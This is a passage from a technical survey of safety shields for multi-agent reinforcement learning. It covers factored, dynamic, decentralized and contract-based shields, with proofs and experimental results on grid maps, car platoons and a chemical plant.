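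The old shield must keep an agent's cell reserved until the agent has gone. If a third agent, C, follows B from cell 5, shield 2 can't let C move to cell 4 in the same step that B tries to leave. Inside a region, agents in a line can all move in the same step because one shield controls them, but at a border the follower has to wait. The last agent in a column of ten therefore crosses at step 19 instead of step 10.

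The new shield must also stay safe if an agent it has admitted does not arrive. A missing agent is harmless if the rule is to avoid collisions, but not if the rule is that cell 3 must never be empty. Shield 1 might let A move left out of cell 3 because B is about to take its place. If shield 2 then blocks B from leaving, cell 3 is empty. The published correctness argument covers a rejected "join" but not a rejected "leave", so the designer has to add that case to the game for rules of this kind.

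### Tests of factored shields

In the 2021 experiments, each shield took less than two minutes to synthesize on a computer with an Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. The researchers tested two agents on four grid maps with CQ-learning, an algorithm in which agents mostly learn independently and consider each other only where they interfere. The table gives averages over ten runs, measured after 1,000 training episodes.

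| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield: steps / return / collisions | Central shield: steps / return | Factored shields: steps / return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 / 89.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 93.9 | 7.3 / 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 / 89.0 / 0.2 | 12.1 / 88.4 | 13.2 / 84.9 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 / 30.4 / 0.9 | 28.4 / 73.9 | 30.0 / 38.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 / 84.8 / 0.3 | 12.0 / 88.4 | 14.0 / 83.8 |

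Neither shield allowed a collision. On every map, agents with factored shields needed more steps than agents with a central shield, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that the delay at borders may be one cause of weaker policies. They describe the learned policies as similar in quality, which matches the results on three of the maps. On the MIT map, the return was almost 50% lower with factored shields, a far larger drop than the 1.6 extra steps can explain, since each step subtracts one point.

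In the navigation task mentioned earlier, shields for 5-by-5 blocks kept four agents free of collisions. The unshielded learner averaged 207 collisions during training in one layout and 14,419 in the other, but it earned higher returns than the shielded learner in the second layout.

### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders cause delays even when a crossing is harmless. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) let the shields follow the agents instead. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. At every step, the algorithm groups the agents, for instance by position. It merges the shields of agents that come close to each other and splits the merged shield when they move apart. It also computes a new shield when an agent tries to leave the states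 its shield covers or the k steps run out.

A merged shield controls both agents at once, so it could let C follow B without a pause. In tests with four agents on grid maps, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields reached their goals in fewer steps.

Dynamic shields also work in unbounded spaces, because no shield has to cover the whole space. Xiao and colleagues tested this with up to 12 agents that move continuously and have momentum. In a task where 12 agents spread out over several targets, a learner with collision penalties but no shield averaged 38.2 collisions and a return of −141. With dynamic shields, the same learning algorithm had no collisions and a return of −129. Control barrier functions, which keep a system safe by constraining its control inputs, also prevented all collisions and gave a return of −138. With four agents,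 the barrier functions did slightly better than the shields.

### What a short lookahead misses

Solving a game for only k steps makes it possible to compute shields during operation, but it guarantees only that the agents can stay safe for k steps.

In the iteration from the first section, the set Wⱼ after j rounds contains the states from which the controller can stay safe for at least j more steps. A k-step shield allows an action if every possible next state is in Wₖ₋₁. The set Wₖ₋₁ contains the winning region W but may be larger.

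For the rover on the slope, W₁ = {0, 1, 2} and W₂ = W = {0, 1}. With k = 2, the shield lets the rover descend from cell 1 to cell 2. At the second step, the rover tries to climb but may slip to cell 3, which is still safe. From there, either move can end in the ravine at the third step. Computing a new shield at every step doesn't help, because once the rover is on cell 2, no action keeps it safe for two more steps. With k = 3, the shield forbids the descent.

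No single k works everywhere. In a one-way passage with k cells and a pit behind the last one, an agent that enters reaches the pit at step k + 1, so a k-step shield lets it enter, and after that it can't avoid the pit. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example of a robot that looks two cells ahead and steps onto a conveyor belt leading to a vat of acid.

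Xiao and colleagues prove that every state is safe while a shield is in use, but not that a safe action remains when the next shield takes over. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes two common remedies for a similar method. One is a separate fail-safe planner that takes over when the shield finds no safe continuation. The other is to require every k-step plan to end in a safe final state, such as standing still where nothing can hit the agent. The agent then always has a safe action, because it can complete its current plan and remain in the final state.

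In the tests with 12 agents, the agents could brake sharply, so stopping can serve as such a final state if the lookahead is longer than the braking time. In a further test, Xiao and colleagues removed the brake and replaced the exact model with a neural network trained on 300,000 roll-outs. The safety rate stayed above 90% but fell by up to 5% when the number of agents rose from four to eight. Because they made both changes at once, the test does not show how much each contributed.

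Shields must also merge while the vehicles are still far enough apart to avoid a collision. Suppose two vehicles approach each other in a lane at their top speed of three cells per step, and each can slow down by one cell per step. Each travels 2 + 1 = 3 cells while braking, so they need six free cells between them. Each step without braking shrinks the gap by another six cells. The shields must therefore merge as soon as fewer than twelve free cells remain, because one more step without braking would leave fewer than six. If they merge when only five are left, the merged shield can't prevent a collision.

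### Replanning within communicating groups

*Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) avoids solving a game. Two agents belong to the same group if they are within a set distance of each other or a chain of nearby agents connects them. Each agent shares the next ℓ steps of its planned path with its group.

If the plans would violate the safety rule, the lowest-priority agent first looks for a new path around the others. If a conflict remains, the agent with the next-lowest priority replans. An agent that can't find a path to its goal takes any safe step. If it has no safe step, it makes each agent between it and a free cell move one cell toward the free cell, but it can't displace the highest-priority agent. An agent that reaches its goal drops in priority, so no agent has to give way forever. Raju and colleagues prove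 that, with n agents, an agent deviates from its plan for at most n²ℓ steps before it reaches its goal. For ten agents that share five steps each (ℓ = 5), the bound is 500 steps.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The safety rule is local, meaning that the whole system is safe whenever every group is safe.
- The map doesn't change, and every move has a predictable result.
- Agents can wait anywhere.
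- The map stays connected if any single link is removed. The six-cell corridor fails this test, and two agents heading for opposite ends of it could never pass.
- All agents share their plans and follow the same priority rule, which a pedestrian, for example, would not.

Computation time grows at most quadratically with the number of agents. On a 50-by-50 grid, resolving a conflict took 0.42 to 8.4 seconds for 20 agents that shared five steps, and 1.7 to 102 seconds for 60 agents that shared ten. The longest times occur when all agents are in one group and interfere with each other. By comparison, Raju and colleagues call a central shield intractable for more than four agents, even on a 5-by-5 grid.

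### One agent that cannot observe its exact state

A single agent can also have a border problem if it is unsure which region it is in. Carr and colleagues address this case by splitting a partially observable model into submodels. Each submodel has a set of core states, such as one quadrant of a maze, plus every state the agent can reach from them in one step. These extra states are absorbing, which means an agent that enters one stays there forever, so the submodel leaves out whatever would happen after the agent exits the core.

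All the submodels use the same record of actions and observations. The program uses this record to work out the set of states the agent could be in, then gives each shield the part of the set that lies in its quadrant. Each shield returns the actions that are safe for its part, and the agent may take only the actions that every shield allows.

Carr and colleagues' safety proof requires every state to be a core state of some submodel, and each submodel to include all the initial states in its region. The proof does not ensure that an action always remains. A state at a border can lose its last action in two ways.

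First, an exit may lead to a state from which the next quadrant's shield can't keep the agent safe. The exit appears harmless in the first submodel because it is absorbing there. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, prevent this by starting with the room that contains the goal and working backwards. An exit counts as a goal for one room only if it lies in the winning region of the next. If that winning region changes, they solve the neighbouring rooms again.

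Second, the agent may not know which side of a border it is on. Suppose "up" is the only safe action on the west side and "down" is the only safe action on the east side. Then no action is allowed by both shields. A shield for the whole maze would have kept the agent from becoming uncertain in this way. Checking the exits one by one doesn't reveal the conflict, so the designer also has to check sets of states that span a border.

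The split can also make the shield stricter. If the agent never starts in a quadrant, that quadrant's submodel begins with a broad set of places where the agent might enter, and the shield has to account for all of them. In the experiments, both the whole shield and the composed one prevented all violations, while unshielded agents averaged 3,153 violations during training. During training, 90% of runs with the whole shield succeeded, compared with 75% for the composed shield. After training, both reached 95%.

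The proof covers only submodels that each keep a subset of the states. Submodels that drop variables, such as one that tracks fuel but not position, need a separate proof.

Carr and colleagues also report that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than other approaches can, but their published measurements do not show this for the number of states. For each of the four test domains, the table compares the largest model for which they could compute a whole shield with the largest they handled in parts.

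| Domain | Largest model shielded as a whole | Largest model shielded in parts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 states | 401 states | 1.6 |
| Refuel | 1,201 states | 4,609 states | 3.8 |
| Intercept | 9,690 states | 49,235 states | 5.1 |
| Evade | 10,368 states | size not reported | unknown |

The number of sets of possible states may have grown much more, but the paper doesn't report it. For the largest Refuel model, computing the whole shield exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds, while the composed shield took 860 seconds, a difference of at least two orders of magnitude.

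### What to check before relying on a split

The regions must cover every state, and each region's border must include every outside state that a single move can reach. In the four-room example of Sheng and colleagues, a robot may slip and travel two cells instead of one. The submodel for the first room therefore has nine cells of its own and four exit cells, two behind each of its two doors. With only one exit cell per door, the submodel would leave out the second cell and any obstacle on it.

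At least one shield must also be able to observe each possible violation. If agents must keep an empty cell between them, two agents on cells 3 and 4 of the corridor violate the rule, but each shield observes only one of them. For such a rule, either the regions must overlap or each shield must observe a strip beyond its border.

The default action must be safe at every border for as long as the other shield might refuse entry. "Stay" works for a robot on an empty floor, but a moving car can't stop instantly. If it needs three cells to brake, it has to request entry at least three cells before the border. If another vehicle could hit it while it waits, stopping isn't safe.

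Late messages make shields more cautious. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds the longest possible delay into the safety game, so an action must be safe for every state the system could have reached since the last observation. A pedestrian who moves up to one cell per step along a grid could be on any of 5 cells after one step and any of 13 after two. In the paper's simulation of a car at a crosswalk, synthesis took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps. Replies to requests to cross between regions can also arrive late, so a shield that has admitted an agent must keep the cell free until the agent arrives or cancels its request.

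Finally, the designer should estimate how many agents may gather in one region. When all the agents come together, dynamic shields merge into a single central shield. Looking only a few steps ahead makes this shield smaller, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of agents. On an open grid, an agent can reach 25 cells within three steps, so the number of joint positions grows almost as fast as in the 5-by-5 block considered earlier. Xiao and colleagues leave the time complexity of their method to future work. With fixed regions, the designer can keep the games small by limiting how many agents each shield admits, but agents refused entry need a safe place to wait outside.

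## One shield per agent without communication

A regional shield checks the joint action of all the agents in its region, so it needs their proposed actions before any of them moves. Agents that cannot exchange messages in time each need their own shield. The designer can coordinate these shields while computing them, but once the system runs, each agent picks an action without knowing what the others will pick.

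### Why the allowed actions form a rectangle

Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, and each can either stay put (action 0) or enter the cell (action 1). As in the earlier example from Adalat and colleagues, only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. A central shield can allow the other three joint actions, because it compares the robots' proposals before they move.

Separate shields cannot allow all three, because robots that choose independently can produce any joint action in their action rectangle. A rectangle that contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains (1, 1).

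| Shield | Robot 1 may choose | Robot 2 may choose | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | depends on robot 2 | depends on robot 1 | 3 |
| Unilateral masks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot 1 has right of way | 0 or 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot 2 has right of way | 0 | 0 or 1 | 2 |

Unilateral masks are too strict here because each robot guards against a move that the other robot's mask already forbids. Giving one robot the right of way removes this duplication and allows two joint actions, the most that any safe rectangle can contain. Since (1, 0) earns the highest reward, the agents can learn the best safe behaviour only if robot 1 has the right of way.

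The rectangle can also change over time. If both shields count steps, they can let robot 1 enter on even steps and robot 2 on odd ones. Each step still allows only two joint actions, but neither robot has to wait forever.

### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compute a central shield first and then split it into local ones. At each step, the central shield reads a label, which is a summary of whatever matters for safety, such as the agents' relative positions. Every agent must be able to work out the same label. For each shield state and label, let C be the set of joint actions that the central shield allows. The algorithm then builds the masks:

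1. Pick any joint action in C and give each agent a mask that contains only its own part.
2. Take an action that is missing from some agent's mask. List the joint actions that adding it would create, by combining it with everything in the other agents' current masks.
3. Add the action if all these joint actions are in C and every agent could still identify the next shield state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other action of every agent.

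For the two robots, suppose the algorithm starts with (0, 0) and tests robot 1 first. Adding "enter" to robot 1's mask creates only (1, 0), which is safe, so the algorithm keeps it. Adding "enter" to robot 2's mask would then create (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the algorithm rejects it, and only robot 1 may enter.

One pass is enough because the masks only grow. An action that fails the test would create the same joint actions if it were tried again later, and possibly more, so it would fail again. The masks are never empty, because each contains the agent's part of the first joint action. Every combination of actions from the masks stays in C, so the local shields give the same guarantee as the central shield. The proof assumes that every agent can take every action in every state.

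There are two reasons to compute the central shield first. First, searching for local shields directly is generally hard and may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could always find the answer. Second, any set of safe local shields together forms a central shield. So if no central shield exists, no safe local shields exist either, and the most permissive central shield allows every joint action that any safe local shields could allow.

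### What the order changes

The first joint action and the order of the tests do not affect safety, but they can change the masks considerably. Suppose two robots stand at a table and can each wait, walk or lift. The table tips over if only one lifts. If the algorithm starts from "both lift", it cannot add an action to either mask, because that would allow one robot to lift alone. If it starts from "both wait", it adds "walk" to both masks, which then allow four joint actions.

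The result is therefore a rectangle that cannot grow, but it may be far from the largest. To search for the best rectangle, a designer must also choose how to measure size. Suppose agent 1 has five actions that are all safe while agent 2 waits, but only three of them are safe if agent 2 moves. Letting agent 1 choose freely and making agent 2 wait gives 5 × 1 = 5 joint actions. Letting agent 2 choose and limiting agent 1 to the three actions gives 3 × 2 = 6. Adalat and colleagues first maximize the total number of actions in the masks, so they would choose the 5-by-1 rectangle, which has 5 + 1 = 6 actions against 3 + 2 = 5. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) maximizes the number of joint actions and would choose the 3-by-2 rectangle. Neither measure depends on which actions earn reward.

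Some safety rules leave almost no freedom in any order. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, an even number of agents must pick a certain action. Any agent free to choose could make the number odd, so the designer must decide in advance which agents will pick it.

### Identifying the shield state

A central shield updates its state using the joint action, but an agent without messages knows only its own action. If two agents disagree about the shield state, they may use masks from different rectangles, and nobody has checked that combination. In the example with even and odd steps, a robot whose step count was off by one could enter at the same time as the other robot.

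Melcer and colleagues illustrate the problem with several valves, each controlled by a different agent. All agents observe the flow through every valve but not the other agents' settings, and an open valve sometimes lets no water through by chance. An agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve cannot tell whether that valve is open or closed. If the shield's state must record the setting, the agent no longer knows the shield's state.

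The second test in step 3 prevents this by requiring that the next label determine the next shield state, whichever allowed joint action the agents took. Suppose the first joint action opens the valve. If the valve's owner could close it instead, "no flow" would be possible in two different shield states, so the algorithm rejects "close" even if closing is safe. The other agents then know the valve's setting because its owner has no choice.

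This loss depends partly on how the designer builds the central shield. If each label occurs in only one shield state, the label alone identifies the state and the test never rejects anything. Removing duplicate shield states before the split can therefore make the local shields more permissive. If, in addition, every set C is a rectangle, the split loses nothing.

Adalat and colleagues require less, since an agent has to know only its own mask, not the whole shield state. An agent whose mask is the same for open and closed valves can safely confuse the two. Supervisory control has a related condition called co-observability.

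### The 2022 experiments

Melcer and colleagues tested their algorithm with two agents on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used for factored shields. The shield depended only on the agents' relative positions, so one shield served all four maps. Synthesizing the central shield took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. In a second test, two particles with momentum had to avoid colliding and stay within 10 units of each other in both dimensions.

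Each agent had five actions, which makes 25 joint actions. The table gives the average number that the shields allowed per shield state.

| Test | Central shield | Local shields | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maps | 23.30 | 22.07 | 5% |
| Particles with momentum | 21.67 | 20.81 | 4% |

These averages count every shield state equally, including states where the agents are too far apart to collide. The local shields are stricter mainly when the agents are close, and then the shields let at most one agent move into a contested area. A small average loss can therefore matter on a map where agents meet in narrow places.

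No shielded agent violated the specification. Melcer and colleagues report that neither kind of shield consistently led to higher returns on the grid maps. On the SUNY map, returns were higher with local shields than with the central shield when starting positions were fixed (86.6 against 83.3), but lower when they were random (73.1 against 78.1). On the Pentagon map with random starts, returns were 80.3 with local shields and 88.4 with the central shield.

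In the particle test, when agents could observe positions but not velocities and started at random, those with local shields surprisingly earned more than those under the central shield (80.5 compared with 70.8). Unshielded agents earned 33.2 and averaged 116 violations in 100 episodes. However, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) repeated the test with 50 random seeds and found no clear difference between local and central shields.

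A central shield may not help independent learners, possibly because it sometimes allows an agent's action and sometimes forbids it, depending on things the agent cannot observe. To the agent, the environment appears to keep changing. A local shield's decisions depend only on what its agent observes.

The main obstacle is the size of the central shield. Even with two agents, it had 71,130 states for the grid maps and 170,348 for the particles before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states. The model must also be correct, because splitting a faulty central shield produces faulty local shields. The researchers wrote several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones.

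### Computing each shield in the agent's own view

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central game by solving a small game for each agent. Its states are the agent's possible observations, meaning the values of the variables the agent can see, and its actions are the agent's own. The game has a transition from one observation to another whenever the full system has a transition between states that give the agent those observations. Other agents' actions and hidden variables thus become moves of the environment.

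The safety property also has to refer to observations. Let φ be a set of safe states of the full system. There are two ways to translate it:

- The ordinary projection of φ contains an observation if *at least one* state that produces it is in φ.
- The restricted projection of φ contains an observation if *every* state that produces it is in φ.

Only the restricted projection is sound. Brorholt and colleagues show this with a two-bit system that starts at (0, 0) and is unsafe at (1, 1). Each agent sees only its own bit and can keep it at 0 or set it to 1. Under the ordinary projection, a 1 counts as safe for agent 1 because (1, 0) is safe, and for agent 2 because (0, 1) is safe. Both local shields therefore allow the agents to set their bits, and the system can reach (1, 1).

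Under the restricted projection, neither agent can safely choose 1, because the other might also choose 1. Each local shield therefore allows only 0. This keeps the system safe but leaves only one joint action, just as unilateral masks did for the two robots.

Let the global property φ be the intersection of properties φ₁, …, φₙ, one for each agent. Suppose every agent i has a local shield that keeps the agent's own game inside the restricted projection of φᵢ, and the system starts in a state whose observations these shields cover. Then, by the projection theorem, the full system stays in φ as long as every agent obeys its shield.

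To prove this by contradiction, suppose some run reaches a state s outside φᵢ although every agent obeys its shield. In agent i's observations, each step of this run is a transition of agent i's game, and the agent took only actions that its shield allows. The shield therefore guarantees that the observation of s lies in the restricted projection of φᵢ. But s produces that observation and is outside φᵢ, so the observation cannot lie in that projection. Hence every run in which all agents obey their shields stays in every φᵢ, and so in φ.

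The last step of the argument fails for the ordinary projection, which might include the observation of s because a different, safe state has the same observation.

### When no local shield exists

The theorem is often of little use because its premise fails. In the earlier example, exactly one of two valves must be open. If each agent sees only its own valve, then whatever it observes, the other valve might be in the same position. The restricted projection is therefore empty, and neither agent has a local shield.

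Dividing the property differently can help. If agent 1 must keep its valve open and agent 2 must keep its valve closed, each agent can observe and guarantee its own requirement. In the two-bit system, making agent 2 alone responsible for keeping its bit at 0 leaves agent 1 unrestricted and gives the larger rectangle, which contains two joint actions. Brorholt and colleagues call finding such local properties "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

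This kind of division fails if an agent cannot guarantee its part alone. For example, a car in a platoon cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, so its shield has to rely on a guarantee from that car.

| | Splitting a central shield | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Largest game | all agents together | one agent's observations |
| Cost of adding agents | exponential | one more small game, if each agent's view stays the same size |
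| What agents must observe | the same safety label | enough variables to judge their own property |
| When local shields exist | whenever a central shield does | only if each agent can guarantee its own property alone |
| Strictness | masks that cannot grow without losing safety or identifiability | guards against everything the other agents could do |
| Extra work for the designer | a label that all agents can compute | a local property for each agent |

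For two or three agents that share a label, splitting a central shield is the more reliable choice, because it succeeds whenever a central shield exists. Projection suits large groups in which each agent interacts with only a few variables.

### When agents observe different things

Agents often don't observe the same label. For example, one warehouse robot may see only its immediate surroundings while another sees a different aisle. The 2024 method of Melcer and colleagues still starts from a central shield, but gives each agent a mask for each of its own observations. The general problem is undecidable, so the algorithm sometimes fails even when suitable shields exist.

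If an agent cannot distinguish two states, it must use the same mask in both, so the rectangles for those states cannot be chosen independently. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. They must choose the same number in one state and different numbers in another, and only agent 1 can distinguish the two states. If the designer fixes agent 1's choice at 0 in both states, agent 2 would have to choose 0 in the first and 1 in the second, which it cannot do because it cannot tell them apart. If the designer fixes agent 2's choice instead, agent 1 can match it in the first state and differ from it in the second, so both states are safe.

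The algorithm first lists every safe rectangle that would become unsafe if enlarged. It starts with the rectangle of all joint actions. Whenever a rectangle contains an unsafe joint action, the algorithm replaces it with one copy per agent and, in each copy, removes the corresponding agent's part of the unsafe joint action. For the two robots, removing (1, 1) produces the two right-of-way rectangles. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, then selects one rectangle for each state so that every agent has at least one action for every observation.

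If the selection fails, the agents can also remember earlier observations. Two successive positions give a velocity, for instance. Melcer and colleagues tested this with two agents that must keep moving in the dark and can see only adjacent cells. Each has a flashlight that reveals the other agent up to five cells away for one step and then must recharge. Neither their 2022 method nor a simpler version without the solver found local shields here. The table gives the average discounted returns, and the violations per 100 episodes for unshielded agents.

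| Grid and recharge setting | Local, no memory | Local, one past observation | Central | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6, 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 by 6, 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 by 10, 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 by 10, 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

Memory helped in every case because it let the agents identify, for a short time after a flash, moves that could not cause a collision. On the small grid, staying safe without communication still reduced returns substantially, especially when the flashlight took longer to recharge. On the large grid, the agents with memory had the highest average returns, but results with central shields and with no shield varied widely between runs.

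Yang and Yoshida let agents use their whole history. The designer describes which sets of states the system may enter next, and a program turns this description into a global shield. Each local shield tracks the states the global shield could be in, given the agent's observations, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Carr and colleagues' single agent also tracks a set of possible states, but in Yang and Yoshida's method each agent has a different set and cannot know the others'.

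This works even for two agents that see nothing. The designer writes a safe sequence of three steps, and each agent follows it by counting steps. In less scripted tests, the shields prevented all collisions but sometimes had no action left that they could guarantee was safe. With three agents on a 4-by-4 grid, this happened to the more permissive shield in 41% of runs when agents saw one cell around them and in 2% when they saw two, so the shield was safe but not non-blocking. A more cautious shield always had an action it could guarantee, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and all three reached their targets in less than 1% of runs. The program can compute bounds on the probability of such failures before the agents run, whatever policies they use.

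All these methods need a model. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead learn shields for fully observable settings where the designer supplies neither a model nor a safety specification. The proofs above do not cover this case because they depend on considering every transition the system could make. In *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, a summary of his doctoral research, Melcer claims to prevent violations completely only where a model is available, and says the work without models aims at "maximizing safety".

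## Contracts between the shields of different agents

A car's shield can assume that the car behind won't hit it only if that car's shield guarantees this. A contract is a set of such guarantees, one per agent, that the other agents' shields may rely on. The agents still exchange no messages while the system runs.

### Why two promises cannot simply support each other

Contracts come from program verification, where engineers prove a large system correct one component at a time. They write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for the claim that any system containing component C and satisfying the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. Under the simplest rule for combining such claims, if C₁ guarantees G without any assumption, and C₂ guarantees P under the assumption G, then C₁ and C₂ together satisfy P. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses this rule for safety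 properties.

Here C₂ relies on C₁, but C₁ relies on nothing. If each component relies on the other, the same reasoning can "prove" something false. With the two robots on either side of an empty cell, the only unsafe joint action is for both to enter. Suppose each robot's contract guarantees that the two will never enter together. Robot 1's shield relies on robot 2's guarantee and so ignores the case in which both enter. Entering is safe in every other case, so the shield allows it. Robot 2's shield allows entering for the same reason. Both robots can then enter at once, which violates both guarantees.

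Two components can safely rely on each other's promises if each promise depends only on what the other component did earlier. Suppose two pumps start switched off, and at every step each pump copies the other's previous setting. Each pump's promise is to stay off. If both were off at the last step, both are off now, so by induction they stay off forever. If each pump copied the other's *current* setting instead, both could switch on together without breaking the copying rule. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) mentions the two common ways to make circular assumptions sound. One is induction over time, which Misra and Chandy used in 1981, and the other is a fixed order of the components.

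Induction over time works for safety promises because a broken safety promise has a first moment of failure, which the induction can rule out. It does not work for liveness, because a failure such as waiting forever has no first moment. For example, if two drivers meet at a junction and each promises to go eventually if the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

Chatterjee and Henzinger extended assume-guarantee reasoning from verification, where the components already exist, to synthesis, where they have yet to be constructed. They called this assume-guarantee synthesis. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) places it between cooperative and adversarial synthesis. In cooperative synthesis, two processes only have to meet their specifications when they run together, so replacing one may cause the other to violate its specification. In adversarial synthesis,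 each process must meet its specification whatever the other does. In assume-guarantee synthesis, each process must meet its specification alongside any partner that meets its own.

The synthesized pair must also meet both specifications when run together. The two robots have identical specifications, so each trivially meets its own whenever the other does, and only the joint requirement constrains them.

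### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid circles by numbering the agents. Agent i's shield may rely on the promises of agents 1 to i − 1 and on no others. Let φᵢ be agent i's promise, a set of states that the system must not leave. Together the promises must imply the global safety property, but they may demand more. For each agent i, the method has three steps:

1. Take the full system and delete every action that the most permissive shield for φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ forbids.
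2. Project the rest onto agent i's observations.
3. Compute a shield that keeps agent i's own game inside the restricted projection of φᵢ.

Suppose every agent has such a shield, and the system starts in a state that all the shields cover. Then, by the assume-guarantee theorem, the full system satisfies every guarantee as long as every agent follows its shield.

The proof is by induction on the shields. Shield 1 relies on nothing, so it maintains φ₁ by the projection theorem from the previous section. Now suppose that shields 1 to i − 1 together maintain φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁. Together they are a correct shield for these promises, and the most permissive shield allows everything that any correct shield allows. The actual shields therefore block every transition that step 1 deleted. Shield i maintains φᵢ in the system that step 1 left, and removing more transitions cannot create a violation. So shields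 1 to i together maintain φ₁ to φᵢ, and all the promises hold once the last shield is added.

Suppose again that both robots at the empty cell promise "we never enter together". Robot 1 relies on no promise, so its shield only lets it stay. Robot 2 relies on robot 1's promise, so its shield lets it stay or enter. This gives robot 2 the right of way, and the two masks form one of the largest safe rectangles. Reversing the order gives robot 1 the right of way.

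Taken literally, step 1 requires a shield for the full state space, which the designer wanted to avoid. But the proof still works if step 1 deletes only some of the transitions that break an earlier promise, because shield i then guards against more than it needs to. The designer can often do this directly with a small local model.

### The car platoon and the chemical plant

In the platoon that Brorholt and colleagues studied, the front car accelerates and brakes at random. Each car behind it chooses once a second whether to accelerate, brake or keep its speed. Cars can travel at up to 20 metres per second forwards and 10 in reverse. The gap between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, they stop and can no longer be controlled.

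The cars are numbered from back to front. Car 1 has no car behind it, so it can keep a safe gap to the car in front without relying on another car. Car 2 cannot, because car 1 might hit it. After the crash, car 2 would stand still, and car 3 could reverse into it. Letting car 2 observe its distance to car 1 would not help, since it may have no room to get away. But if car 1 guarantees that it will keep its gap safe, a crash from behind is no longer possible in car 2's game, and a shield for car 2 exists. Car 3 can then rely on car 2, and so on up to the front.

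All the cars observe the same kinds of variables and give the same guarantee, so one shield works for all of them. Computing it for the full range of gaps took 6.5 seconds, and Brorholt and colleagues used it for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten. The central computation for just three cars, with the same range of gaps, was far from finished after 12 hours.

In the chemical plant, some guarantees have to be stricter than the global rule. Ten production units each have a storage tank. A unit can open and close its inlets, but it cannot stop others from drawing on its tank. No tank may reach 50 litres, and the tanks of units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside provider may deliver less than the consumer draws. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to guarantee that its tank would never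 run empty. Units 1 to 3 rely on no other unit, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on through the network. Computing the shields took less than a second, although the ten units have more than a billion joint actions.

### Training one agent after another

Ordered promises can also make learning easier. Agents that learn at the same time keep changing each other's environment, so Brorholt and colleagues propose cascading learning, which trains agents one after another. An agent depends on another if the other's actions can change the probabilities of what the first agent observes. If these dependencies form no cycle, the algorithm trains an agent that depends on no other, fixes its policy, and continues with an agent that depends only on those it has already trained.

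Without shields, each car in the platoon depends on the car ahead, which it reacts to, and the car behind, which might hit it, so the dependencies form cycles. The shields prevent collisions between the cars, so each car depends only on the cars ahead. Training therefore starts with the front car, although the chain of guarantees starts at the back. Training in the chemical plant also runs in the reverse order of the guarantees, starting with unit 10.

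During training, each agent sees the same distribution of observations as in the finished system, because agents that train later cannot influence what it observes. If each agent finds the unique best policy for its own costs, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent's costs can fall without another's rising. The total cost may still be higher than necessary, for example because the front agent is not trained to drive more smoothly for the benefit of the cars behind it.

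The table gives the lowest costs that Brorholt and colleagues report. In the platoon, each car's cost is the sum of its distances to the car ahead during a 100-second episode. They ran MAPPO, a common multi-agent learning algorithm, without shields but with large penalties for unsafe states.

| Learner | Shields | Car platoon | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading learning | yes | 26,435 | 172 |
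| One policy for all agents | yes | slightly below 71,871, the cost of random actions | 292 |
| MAPPO | no | 16,854 | 291 |

MAPPO produced the lowest-cost platoon policy, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. With one reading per second, its cost corresponds to an average gap of about 19 metres, compared with 29 under cascading learning. MAPPO's results also varied widely, and penalties often pushed the cost above 100,000 even at the end of training.

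These figures do not isolate the effect of the shields, because the learning methods also differed. MAPPO trained neural networks, whereas the cascading learner divided the state space into regions and refined them.

### Promises that rely on each other

Some promises cannot be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones. Suppose two robots carry a beam, and both ends fall if either robot lets go. If each robot promises that its own end will stay up, whichever robot comes first in the order cannot guarantee this, because the other might let go. The designer could avoid this circular dependency by having each robot promise an action ("always grip") instead of a result, but would then have to know in advance which actions to require.

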